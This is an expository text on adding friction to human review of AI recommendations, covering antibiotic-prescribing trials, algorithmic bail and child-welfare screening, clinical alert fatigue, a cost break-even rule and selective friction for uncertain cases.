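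Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, randomly assigned practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive some combination of three measures, or none, for 18 months:

- Justification: when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for an infection that did not call for one, the software asked for a written reason and put it in the patient's record. Cancelling the order made the request go away.
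- Peer comparison: a monthly email told each clinician whether they were a "top performer" in avoiding unnecessary antibiotics.
- Suggested alternatives: a pop-up box listed other treatments.

With the justification prompt, inappropriate prescribing fell 18 percentage points, from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits. It also fell 11 points in the control practices, so the prompt accounts for about seven of the 18. The USC Schaeffer Center's press release on the follow-up, *Without a ‘Nudge;’ Old Prescribing Habits Die Hard*, presents the 18 points as the reduction compared with the control group. That cannot be right, because its own figures put the two groups only about eight points apart when the trial ended. Peer comparison also reduced prescribing significantly. The pop-up with alternatives did not, but its estimated effect was about as large as that of peer comparison, so the trial is poor evidence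 that interruption alone has no effect.

An earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, shows why the control group matters. All clinicians completed an educational module, and inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across the whole pilot. None of the three measures had a significant effect on this rate, though so little inappropriate prescribing remained that the pilot had little chance of detecting one. A clinic that had introduced only the justification prompt and compared the two years would have credited the prompt with the entire fall. Prescribing for other respiratory diagnoses also fell, which suggests that clinicians were not simply relabelling patients to get round the rules.

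Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, checked the practices again 12 months after the main trial's measures stopped. The USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* gives these rates of inappropriate prescribing:

| Group | End of the trial | 12 months later |
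|---|---|---|
| Justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Control | 14% | 12% |

The gap between the justification group and the control group shrank from about eight points to about two. CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* that only the peer comparison group was still doing significantly better than the control group. The researchers suggest that the effect of peer comparison lasted longer because it did not depend on a prompt in the record, and because careful prescribing may have become part of those doctors' self-image. Many doctors in the justification group seem to have avoided antibiotics only while prescribing them required a written explanation.

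Two findings carry over to AI review with reasonable confidence. First, requiring written reasons kept working for 18 months of ordinary practice, far longer than any laboratory experiment with AI advice has lasted. Second, doctors did less of what they had to explain, as the formula predicts. The requirement helped because it applied only to an act that the researchers knew in advance was usually wrong. Requiring reviewers to explain every override similarly discourages them from disagreeing with the model, even when the model is wrong.

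The trial cannot show whether writing a reason made doctors think. They may have reconsidered the diagnosis, cancelled the order because that was quicker, or worried about how the explanation would look in the record. All three lead to fewer unnecessary prescriptions, so the distinction hardly matters for antibiotics. It matters a great deal when someone reviews an AI's recommendation, because only reconsidering helps the reviewer tell a right output from a wrong one. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of trials in children, also found the most consistent reductions with measures that included accountability and feedback, but that combination doesn't isolate the effect of written reasons either.

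### Reasons demanded only for overrides

Two American public services that use algorithmic scores have required a reason for one decision but not for its alternative. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. If the score was low or moderate, the default was to release the defendant without requiring money, and a judge had to give a reason only for departing from that default.

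In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, and concluded that a recommendation of leniency made judges considerably more lenient in cases near the cut-off. She suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it, whereas one who departed from it must defend the decision alone. The default and the duty to explain departures were introduced together, so her results do not show how much of the effect came from requiring written reasons.

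The duty did little to restrain judges. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar who also studied the Kentucky law, found that bail practice changed at first, but judges gradually returned to their old habits. Having to give reasons also didn't make the departures even-handed. In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges overrode the lenient default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

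Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a stricter rule for calls about possible child abuse or neglect. Since 2016, a model has scored the calls, and call screeners decide which families to investigate. The highest scores trigger a mandatory investigation, which a screener can start alone but can skip only with a supervisor's approval.

For a time, a software fault caused the tool to display some miscalculated scores, so researchers could check whether screeners still disagreed when they should. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed approval. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, which could contradict a bad score.

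This reflects well on the screeners but doesn't test the approval rule, because they all worked under it. Nobody knows how many more wrong scores they would have overridden without it. The overrides that the rule deters can be valuable. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that by following the algorithm alone, the county would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children, and that the screeners' decisions cut this gap to nine points. Discretion narrowed a racial gap in Allegheny County but widened one in Kentucky, so a designer cannot assume that discouraging overrides will make a system fairer or less fair.

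Both rules address mistakes in only one direction. A Kentucky judge who releases a dangerous defendant because of a wrong score writes nothing, and a screener who sends an investigator to a family because of a faulty score needs no one's approval. These are cases of overreliance, and they leave no explanation for anyone to examine.

### What the reviewer should have to write

Free text lets the reviewer record anything, including a fact the designer did not foresee, such as a forged invoice. It also takes the most time and is the easiest to fill in without giving a real reason. After a few weeks, the claims reviewer will have found the shortest entry the software accepts, perhaps "agree with model" or "per file", and will type it without looking at the claim. A minimum length only produces a longer stock phrase. If the law requires the organisation to document its review, such phrases may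 fill the record without improving the decisions.

Choosing a reason from a menu is quicker than writing one, and the organisation can count the results. If reviewers choose "invoice contradicts the recommendation" 40 times in a month, it can investigate why the model misreads invoices. But recognising a plausible reason in a list takes less thought than coming up with one, and the list may suggest a reason the reviewer did not have. A reviewer in a hurry will pick the first option, or "other". To detect reviewers who pick the first option without reading the rest, the organisation can shuffle the order from case to case and check whether the top option is always the most popular.

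Both formats usually ask the reviewer to support her decision. Asking for a reason against it may work better. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980) had people answer general knowledge questions and state how confident they were. Writing a reason why their answer might be wrong brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, whereas writing a reason in its favour made no difference. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) gave people with strong views on the death penalty evidence on both sides. Participants were less biased when asked to consider how they would have judged the same research if it had produced the opposite result, but asking them to be fair did not reduce their bias. Psychologists call this technique considering the opposite.

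The claims reviewer would see the prompt "name one reason this recommendation could be wrong" before she accepts or rejects the recommendation. Because she answers the prompt either way, it adds the same effort to both choices. It also directs her to look for contrary evidence, which should help against automation bias. One reason is probably enough. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) found that asking people for many arguments against a conclusion could backfire. People who struggle to think of a tenth objection may take the difficulty as a sign that the conclusion is right.

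The prompt can do harm when the AI is right. With a model that is right on 80% of claims, 160 of the reviewer's 200 daily prompts require her to invent an objection to a correct recommendation, and she may persuade herself. If she overturns an extra 5% of these, she has to catch another 20% of the model's errors to keep the total number of errors from rising. The prompt can also become routine, like the others. "The model may be missing information" is true of every claim, so she could give that answer every time. A stricter version would make her name the document that would show the error, such as the plumber's invoice, so that she at least has to know what the file contains.

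None of these experiments on considering the opposite involved AI advice, and few studies have directly tested written reasons with AI. In the closest recent test, by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who used a manipulative chatbot wrote a response to a warning, not a justification of their choice. Ghosh and colleagues tested questions about the assumptions behind AI-written plans, which is a different task from a single yes-or-no decision. An experiment on justification itself would need four groups: one that gives reasons only for accepting, one only for rejecting, one for both and one for neither. It would also have to report overreliance and underreliance separately. Without the group that explains only its acceptances, researchers could not tell whether people were reasoning better or just preferred the option that required no writing.

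Language models now let reviewers produce written reasons with almost no effort. A reviewer can paste the case and the recommendation into a chatbot and ask for a two-sentence justification. The result will mention the right policy clause and the date of the leak, and it will look better than what she would have written in a hurry. Some of the physicians in the diagnosis trial took a similar shortcut, even though they had no queue to clear. In the formula, *k* falls to nearly zero, so the tilt towards accepting disappears, but so does any thinking that the demand was meant to produce.

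The chatbot will also generate arguments for whichever side the reviewer names. If she asks why the claim should be refused, she gets reasons for refusing it, and reading them may make her more confident in a recommendation she never checked. An objection from a separate model could be useful evidence if the software labels it as machine-generated and still prompts her for her own assessment of it.

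Filtering for stock phrases will not catch reasons of this kind, because each is specific to its case. Answering a question in person is harder to delegate. If a colleague asks a reviewer why she refused Tuesday's burst-pipe claim, she needs to have read the file to answer, however well written her reason in the log is.

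## What friction costs and when it pays

Friction takes up reviewers' time. It can also lead them to reject correct outputs, irritate them until they work around it, and lose its effect with repetition. An organisation has to weigh these drawbacks against the errors that friction prevents.

### Time and the review queue

Suppose a reviewer checks an AI's decisions on 500 social media posts a day. She spends 54 seconds on each, which takes 450 minutes of her eight-hour day. Her employer then adds a 30-second wait after she has read each post. For 500 posts, the wait would add 250 minutes. Each post now takes 84 seconds, so she can finish only 342 of the 500 that arrive each day.

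The backlog grows by 158 posts a day. After 20 working days it stands at 3,160, more than nine days' work, and it will keep growing unless fewer posts arrive or the employer adds capacity.

Queues lengthen even before reviewers run out of capacity, because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest model, with random arrivals and random review times, the average number of cases waiting or under review is ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the arrival rate divided by the rate at which reviewers can complete cases. If friction makes each review 19% longer, a team at 80% of capacity moves to 95%, and this average rises from 4 cases to 19.

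The employer can hire about 46% more reviewers, let some posts through unreviewed, or expect the reviewer to keep up. If she has to finish 500 posts in eight hours, she has just under 58 seconds per post and spends 30 of them waiting, which leaves about 28 seconds for reading, roughly half what she had before.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested how well two-step review works when people have to hurry in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). In their second experiment, 316 people chose medicines for fictional sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. An inferior medicine earned half a point, so the AI alone would have scored 70%. Everyone worked for 20 minutes, some with a 60-second countdown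 for each alien.

| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, one-step | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No timer, two-step | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Timer, one-step | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Timer, two-step | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without the timer, one-step and two-step review did not differ detectably on any measure. With it, two-step review reduced overreliance (which here includes accepting the inferior medicine) by 15 points and took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, but scores did not differ detectably. In the veterinary radiology experiment, which had no timer, two-step review didn't take detectably longer either. Two-step review may therefore take longer mainly when people are in a hurry, because one-step review lets them save time by following the AI.

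At these average speeds, someone with a timer finishes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with one-step review, earning about 21.7 points, and about 22 with two-step review, earning about 16.6. If the AI's answers to the other seven puzzles were used without review, they would add about 5.2 points, bringing the two-step total to 21.8. On this task, then, a team too small to review everything carefully would have done about equally well using one-step review on every case or two-step review on three-quarters of them. If unreviewed cases have to wait instead, two-step review leaves a quarter of the work for the next day.

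In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off every five minutes. Participants who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it disappeared. If reviewers behave the same way, a rushed month could leave them with habits that last after the queue clears.

### Right actions that friction blocks

Hospitals have used friction in prescribing software for more than 20 years. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another, an alert interrupts her. This reverses the roles in AI review, because the doctor proposes the action and the software checks it. But like a forcing function, the alert intervenes before a proposed action takes effect, and it can block right actions as well as wrong ones.

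Most alerts let the doctor continue with a click. A hard stop blocks the order until the doctor takes a further step, usually calling the pharmacy. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop, which the two ran with colleagues at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. In the control group, pharmacists continued to phone clinicians who prescribed the two drugs together.

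For half of nearly 2,000 clinicians, the software blocked orders for the second drug, an antibiotic. They could still get it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that it was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. Clinicians dropped the order (did not repeat it within ten minutes) after 57% of the 194 alerts. The control group did so on 13.5% of the 148 occasions when an alert would have appeared.

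The hospital's ethics board at first doubted whether it was ethical to deny the control group such a promising alert. It later stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed or prevented treatment for four of the 52 patients it concerned. One received a needed antibiotic three days late, a critically ill patient did not get a preventive antibiotic, and two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The researchers found no infection or clot in the records that these lapses could have caused.

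The trial's main measure could even count such a lapse as a success. A clinician who gave up on a drug the patient needed was counted as making the desired response, just like one who avoided a dangerous combination. The researchers found the harm only because they checked for it every month. They did not establish how many bleeds the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that its benefits may or may not have outweighed its harms. An organisation that judges a forcing function by how many AI outputs its reviewers reject would have the same difficulty telling good rejections from harmful ones.

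### Overrides and workarounds

Clinicians dismiss most of the alerts they can override. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

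These rates do not measure how often doctors make mistakes, because many alerts are irrelevant to the patient. If 5% of a hospital's alerts are relevant and doctors accept 8% of all alerts, the accepted alerts could include every relevant one or none.

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where interruptive alerts appeared 53,106 times a month on its wards and took up about 71 hours of staff time. That is less than five seconds per alert, which is hardly enough to check a patient's record, so staff probably gave the alerts little thought.

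People in the 2021 meal experiment, who used forcing designs for a few minutes, rated them only slightly lower than plain explanations. Clinicians who work with alerts every day complain more. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, an interview study, they said hard stops were unhelpful and caused delays. The same health system had earlier tried a sepsis warning that required the team to meet promptly to discuss the patient. Clinicians were lukewarm about it, especially when it contradicted their own impression, which is a problem for designers because a forcing function is most useful when the reviewer's impression is wrong.

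Timing affects how people respond to prompts. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports that clinicians quickly dismiss alerts that appear as they open a patient's chart, because they have usually opened it for another reason. A prompt about a claim should therefore appear when the reviewer is judging that claim.

A workaround doesn't always save effort. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians who postponed an alert about helping patients stop smoking spent as much time on it as those who completed it, partly because it kept coming back. But clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to ones that didn't, so removing the interruption would have removed much of the benefit.

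### Attention that wears out

Clinicians may ignore alerts because too many are uninformative, or because they grow used to any alert they see often, even an informative one. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them, and received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted almost none.

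Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was associated with a further 10% drop. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These results favour the first explanation, although the clinicians being compared also differed in other ways, and only six new reminders were tracked.

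Other alerts did become less effective over time. Ancker and colleagues cite one that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, where the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The nearly hard stop in Philadelphia worked best in its first three months and steadily less well after that, though it still made a difference when the trial ended. But the request for written reasons in the antibiotic trial kept working for 18 months, perhaps because it appeared only for orders that were usually wrong.

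Attention to a repeated prompt can fade quickly, an effect called habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed computer security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that. It dropped much less when the warnings were polymorphic, meaning their appearance changed each time.

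In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed 102 students for three weeks to see whether they heeded warnings, which a brain scan cannot show. Each weekday the students downloaded and ranked phone apps, and before each download a warning listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers had told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging purchases to a credit card. About half saw the same warning design every time, and the rest saw one that changed at random among several variations. Students heeded the warnings less as the weeks went by, but the decline was much smaller with the changing design. In a separate laboratory experiment, attention to the warnings partly recovered overnight.

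Changing the form of a prompt therefore seems to slow habituation, at least for three weeks. *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, cautions that warnings that change eventually lose their effect too. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 repeat of an experiment on habituation to warnings, with money at stake, that apparently failed to reproduce the original data.

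Designers can also slow people down at the risky step. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested security dialogs that briefly blocked a dangerous choice to draw attention to the information that mattered. *SoK* describes another experiment in which people had to wait a few seconds before they could click a link in an email. They fell for fewer phishing messages, but they had to wait on every link.

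Vance's students had a short list of forbidden permissions, so anyone who read the warning knew what to do, but a claims reviewer who notices a prompt still has to find the error in the file. A new colour or layout may keep her looking at the prompt without making the claim easier to judge.

### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong on a case. Friction raises the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output by *g*, and each correction avoids a loss of *L*. It also raises the chance that she spoils a right output by *h*, and each such mistake costs *M*. Her extra time costs *c* on every case, whether the AI is right or wrong. The average gain per case is then *p* × *g* × *L*, and the average loss is (1 − *p*) × *h* × *M* + *c*, so friction pays when

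*p* × *g* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *h* × *M* + *c*

Solving for *p* gives the error rate above which friction pays:

*p* > (*h* × *M* + *c*) / (*g* × *L* + *h* × *M*)

The insurer's forcing function in the first worked example cut overreliance from 70% to 50% and raised underreliance from 5% to 10%, so *g* = 0.20 and *h* = 0.05. Suppose either kind of mistake costs $1,000 and the extra time costs $5 per claim. Friction then pays only if *p* is above (50 + 5) / (200 + 50) = 0.22. The insurer's model is wrong on 20% of claims, just below that threshold. Per claim, friction saves $40 because reviewers catch more of the model's errors, loses $40 because they reject more of its correct answers, and costs $5 in time. The net loss is $5 per claim, or $1,000 a day at 200 claims a day.

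Spoiled right answers account for most of the threshold, which would fall only to 0.20 if the reviewer's time were free. Time matters more when the queue is full, because every extra minute on one claim also delays the claims behind it. If these delays raised *c* to $50, the threshold would rise to 0.40.

A larger loss from an uncorrected error changes the answer much more. With the other figures unchanged:

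| Loss from an uncorrected error (*L*) | Friction pays if the AI is wrong more often than |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 case in 4.5 |
| $10,000 | 1 case in 37 |
| $100,000 | 1 case in 365 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 case in 3,637 |

Friction can be worthwhile where errors are irreversible, even if the AI is almost always right. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim can usually pay it later, but a hospital cannot undo a fatal dose. An extra minute spent checking a dose can therefore be justified, as long as the delay does little harm when the dose is right.

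The argument depends on *M* staying small. If spoiling a right answer also costs $100,000, the threshold returns to 0.20, because the time cost is then negligible and only the ratio of the two losses matters. The ethics board in Philadelphia faced this kind of problem, because bleeding can be very serious, but so can an untreated infection in a critically ill patient.

It also assumes that *g* stays at 0.20 when errors are rare, which is doubtful. In the meal experiment, the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. A reviewer whose AI errs once in 365 cases answers the same prompt 364 times between errors, and the research on alerts suggests that she will stop giving it much thought. If *g* fell to 0.02, friction against a $100,000 loss would be worth its cost only if the AI erred more than once in 37 cases, and if *g* fell to zero, friction would never be worth its cost, however large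 the loss.

### Whether the reviewer can recognise the error

Making a reviewer think harder can help only if she is able to recognise the error. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people working without it did 41 points better than those who saw its explanations. Forcing achieved a *g* of 0.19, compared with a maximum of 0.41 if friction can do no more than restore a person's unaided judgment.

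Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give an idea of how often reviewers have such ability. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people or AI alone.

The direction of the second result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as a reviewer does.

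Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. They classified photographs of birds with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Someone who can't tell fake reviews from real ones has little basis for deciding when to overrule it.

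The meta-analysis doesn't measure *g* directly, since few of these experiments set out to vary friction. Average accuracy is also an imperfect guide to *g*, which depends on how well the reviewer does on the cases the AI gets wrong. For example, a claims reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall may still recognise forged invoices that the model always misses, and friction could help her with those claims.

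Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older, non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. More capable systems have therefore not removed this shortfall. It was smaller when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers treat that finding as exploratory.

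Software agents did nearly all of the searching, reading and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and another AI model checked a larger sample, so the figures may contain undetected errors. But the figures closely match those of the earlier analysis, which people compiled by hand.

If AI systems keep improving relative to their reviewers, both *p* and *g* will tend to fall, because the AI will make fewer errors and the remaining ones will be harder for a person to see. Friction would then be worthwhile mainly where a single error does great damage and the reviewer has some way to detect it, such as a document or test result that the AI did not use.

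*g* also varies between reviewers. Swaroop and colleagues studied participants under time pressure who had seen a mixture of procedures. Those who tended to overrely scored 55% on hard puzzles with one-step review and 70% with two-step review. Answering first did not raise the others' scores. The researchers did this analysis only after the experiment, but it suggests that an average *g* can hide a large benefit for some people on some cases.

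### Preserving reviewers' skill

Friction might also help by keeping reviewers in practice. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fraction problems, some with a chatbot that had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 73% and skipped 11%.

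The way the researchers excluded participants had probably left more people with weak arithmetic in the chatbot group. A second experiment with 585 people corrected this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipped problems was not significant.

How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. The 61% who said they had mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The two groups had scored about the same on the earlier test. However, participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task.

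These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the people without AI had just practised on a dozen similar problems. The results may reflect missed practice more than lost skill, and they don't show what happens to a claims reviewer with ten years' experience. *AutoAnalysis* also draws no conclusion about long-term skill.

Nor does every kind of friction help people learn, as the nutrition experiments showed for answering first.

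Even a small effect on skill could change the result of the break-even rule, though. Suppose friction helps the claims reviewer keep her skills, so that in later years she corrects a share of wrong outputs one percentage point higher than she otherwise would. If the model is wrong on 20% of claims and each error costs $1,000, that saves 0.20 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $2 on every claim she later handles. If she handles about as many claims then as now, a gain of 2.5 percentage points would cover the $5 per claim that the insurer loses by using friction today.

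An insurer could probably provide the same practice in less time by having the reviewer decide ten claims a day without the model's recommendation and then compare her answers with the correct ones. She would exercise her judgment and get the feedback she otherwise lacks. At three minutes each, reading those claims would take half an hour, compared with 100 minutes for a 30-second wait on all 200.

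## Applying friction only to selected cases

The insurer's forcing function narrowly failed the break-even rule because the model is wrong on 20% of claims, and friction saves more than it costs only when that rate is above 22%. But the 20% is an average, and the model may be wrong on one in three disputed water leaks and only one in fifty broken windows. Friction would then save money on the leaks and lose money on the windows. Selective friction keeps the same reviewer on every case but adds friction only to chosen ones. Selective escalation sends only chosen cases to fuller review or to a second reviewer.

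Both follow the same procedure:

1. The software gives each case a score that estimates how much it would gain from extra attention.
2. It compares the score with a threshold set by the organisation.
3. If the score is below the threshold, the case goes through ordinary review. If it is above, the software adds friction, such as asking for the reviewer's own answer first, or sends the case to someone else.

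An insurer can also set two thresholds, adding friction to cases that score above the lower one and a second reviewer to those above the higher one. Lowering a threshold catches more errors, but if the score predicts errors well, each additional case is less likely to contain one. The insurer should stop lowering a threshold when the error rate among the next cases falls to the break-even rate.

### What the score can measure

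The cheapest score is the model's own uncertainty, since many models already attach a probability to each answer. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy. For a choice between paying and refusing, this is

H = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*)

where *q* is the probability the model gives to "pay". Entropy is 0 when the model is certain either way and 1 when *q* is 50%. At 80% it is about 0.72, so a threshold of 0.72 flags every claim with a *q* between 20% and 80%. The score is useful only if the model is reasonably well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims it rates at 80% turn out as predicted. Sargeant and colleagues point out that neural networks can be accurate and still poorly calibrated.

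Another possible score is disagreement between the reviewer and the AI. This can expose errors the AI makes with full confidence, if the reviewer gets the case right. It requires two-step review on every case, so it saves the second reviewer's time but not the first's. It also misses cases where the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake.

Two breast cancer screening trials used AI scores to select cases for further checks. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score passed a set level, the case went to a consensus discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which researchers approached people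 whose mammogram looked normal but whose AI score was in the top 6.9%. They randomly assigned some of those who agreed to take part to a more thorough check, an MRI scan.

A score can also reflect what an error would cost. A $60,000 fire claim with a 5% chance of error has an expected loss of $3,000, while a $500 phone claim with a 40% chance has an expected loss of $200. Errors that the insurer can reverse should count for less because they cost less. If the insurer doesn't trust the model's probabilities, it can route claims by amount alone. But the model may rarely be wrong on large claims, and the reviewer would then see many prompts on claims that contain no errors.

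The software can instead score the reviewer, because someone who has come to trust the model highly may be more likely to accept its next mistake. It can also select cases at random, which finds errors only at the average rate but gives every kind of error the same chance of selection.

### A queue of 1,000 claims

Suppose 1,000 claims arrive in a week. The model marks 400 as uncertain and is wrong on 140 of them (35%). It is wrong on 60 of the other 600 (10%). As in the first worked example, friction lowers the reviewer's overreliance from 70% to 50% and raises her underreliance from 5% to 10%. She spends two minutes on a claim without friction and three with it.

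| Friction on | Errors caught | Right answers spoiled | Wrong final decisions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claims | 60 | 40 | 180 | 33 |
| All 1,000 claims | 100 | 80 | 180 | 50 |
| The 400 uncertain claims | 88 | 53 | 165 | 40 |
| 400 claims chosen at random | 76 | 56 | 180 | 40 |

With friction on the uncertain claims, she catches 70 of the 140 errors among them and 18 of the 60 among the rest. She makes 15 fewer wrong decisions that week than under any other arrangement, and the work fits into 40 hours. Choosing claims at random takes as long and doesn't improve accuracy, so the whole gain comes from using the score to choose them.

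Uniform friction still catches the most errors. If missing an error did ten times as much damage as changing a correct answer to a wrong one, applying friction to every claim would lead to the least damage, provided the insurer had the extra ten hours.

Now suppose the model makes most of its mistakes with high confidence. For instance, fraudsters may submit forged invoices that the model classifies as ordinary. It is still wrong on 200 claims, but only 60 of them are among the 400 uncertain claims. The results for no friction, uniform friction and random selection stay the same. With friction on the uncertain claims, the reviewer now catches 72 errors but changes 57 right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 185 wrong decisions. That is five more than with no friction, and the review takes nearly seven hours longer.

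This is a severe case, because the model is wrong more often on the claims it is more certain about. If it were wrong on 20% of both flagged and unflagged claims, selecting claims by its uncertainty would work no worse than selecting them at random. Comparing error rates on flagged and unflagged claims for which the insurer knows the correct outcome can show which situation applies.

### More time for uncertain cases

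*Deciding Fast and Slow*, a study of anchoring that gave people 10 to 25 seconds per decision, tested selective friction in its second experiment. 479 people predicted whether students would pass a class. They saw three facts about each student that the AI did not use, such as weekly study hours, so they had a real chance of correcting it. The AI was right on 60% of the 40 test cases. Its confidence was low on half of the 40 cases and high on the other half.

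One group had 25 seconds for each low-confidence case and 10 seconds for each high-confidence case. A second group had the same times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. Two comparison groups had the same total time, spread evenly across cases in one group and assigned at random in the other. A fifth group worked without the AI.

| | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
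|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| More time when confidence was low | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| More time, with confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |
| No AI | 61.9% | 61.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference to the errors it was meant to catch. Extra time with the confidence label helped, but no group saw the label without the extra time, so the label may account for most of the improvement. Even with both, people caught far fewer of these errors than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group.

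The researchers had proved that the best policy is to give low-confidence cases as much time as possible, assuming that extra time helps only on those cases. But participants who had extra time and no label agreed with the AI on 84% of the high-confidence cases, compared with about 88% in the two comparison groups, and so lost some correct answers. The researchers suspect that getting more time only on the AI's weakest cases made people think the AI was worse than it was.

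### Friction on chosen topics

Adding friction to some cases can thus change how people treat the rest. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer example. The researchers asked 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on American foreign policy, elementary mathematics, computer science and biology. Participants could click a button to see a language model's answer.

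Before the main test, everyone took a quiz with five questions on each topic. In the friction group, anyone who outscored the model on a topic had to click a second button to see its answers on that topic. A message beside the button asked whether they really wanted to see the prediction and showed their estimated score and the model's. This extra step applied to 49 people in mathematics, 42 in foreign policy, 12 in computer science and nobody in biology.

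People in the friction group looked at the model's answers less often on all four topics, including biology, but their accuracy did not change significantly. They also gave lower estimates of the model's accuracy on every topic and tended to be more confident in themselves. The message is a likely cause, since someone who has just read that she beats the model at mathematics may assume that she also beats it at biology, even though the quiz showed the opposite.

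The experiment recorded only final answers, so it cannot show whether people avoided wrong answers from the model or went without help they needed. It also cannot separate the effect of the second click from that of the message. A plain delay on mathematics questions might not have affected results on biology questions.

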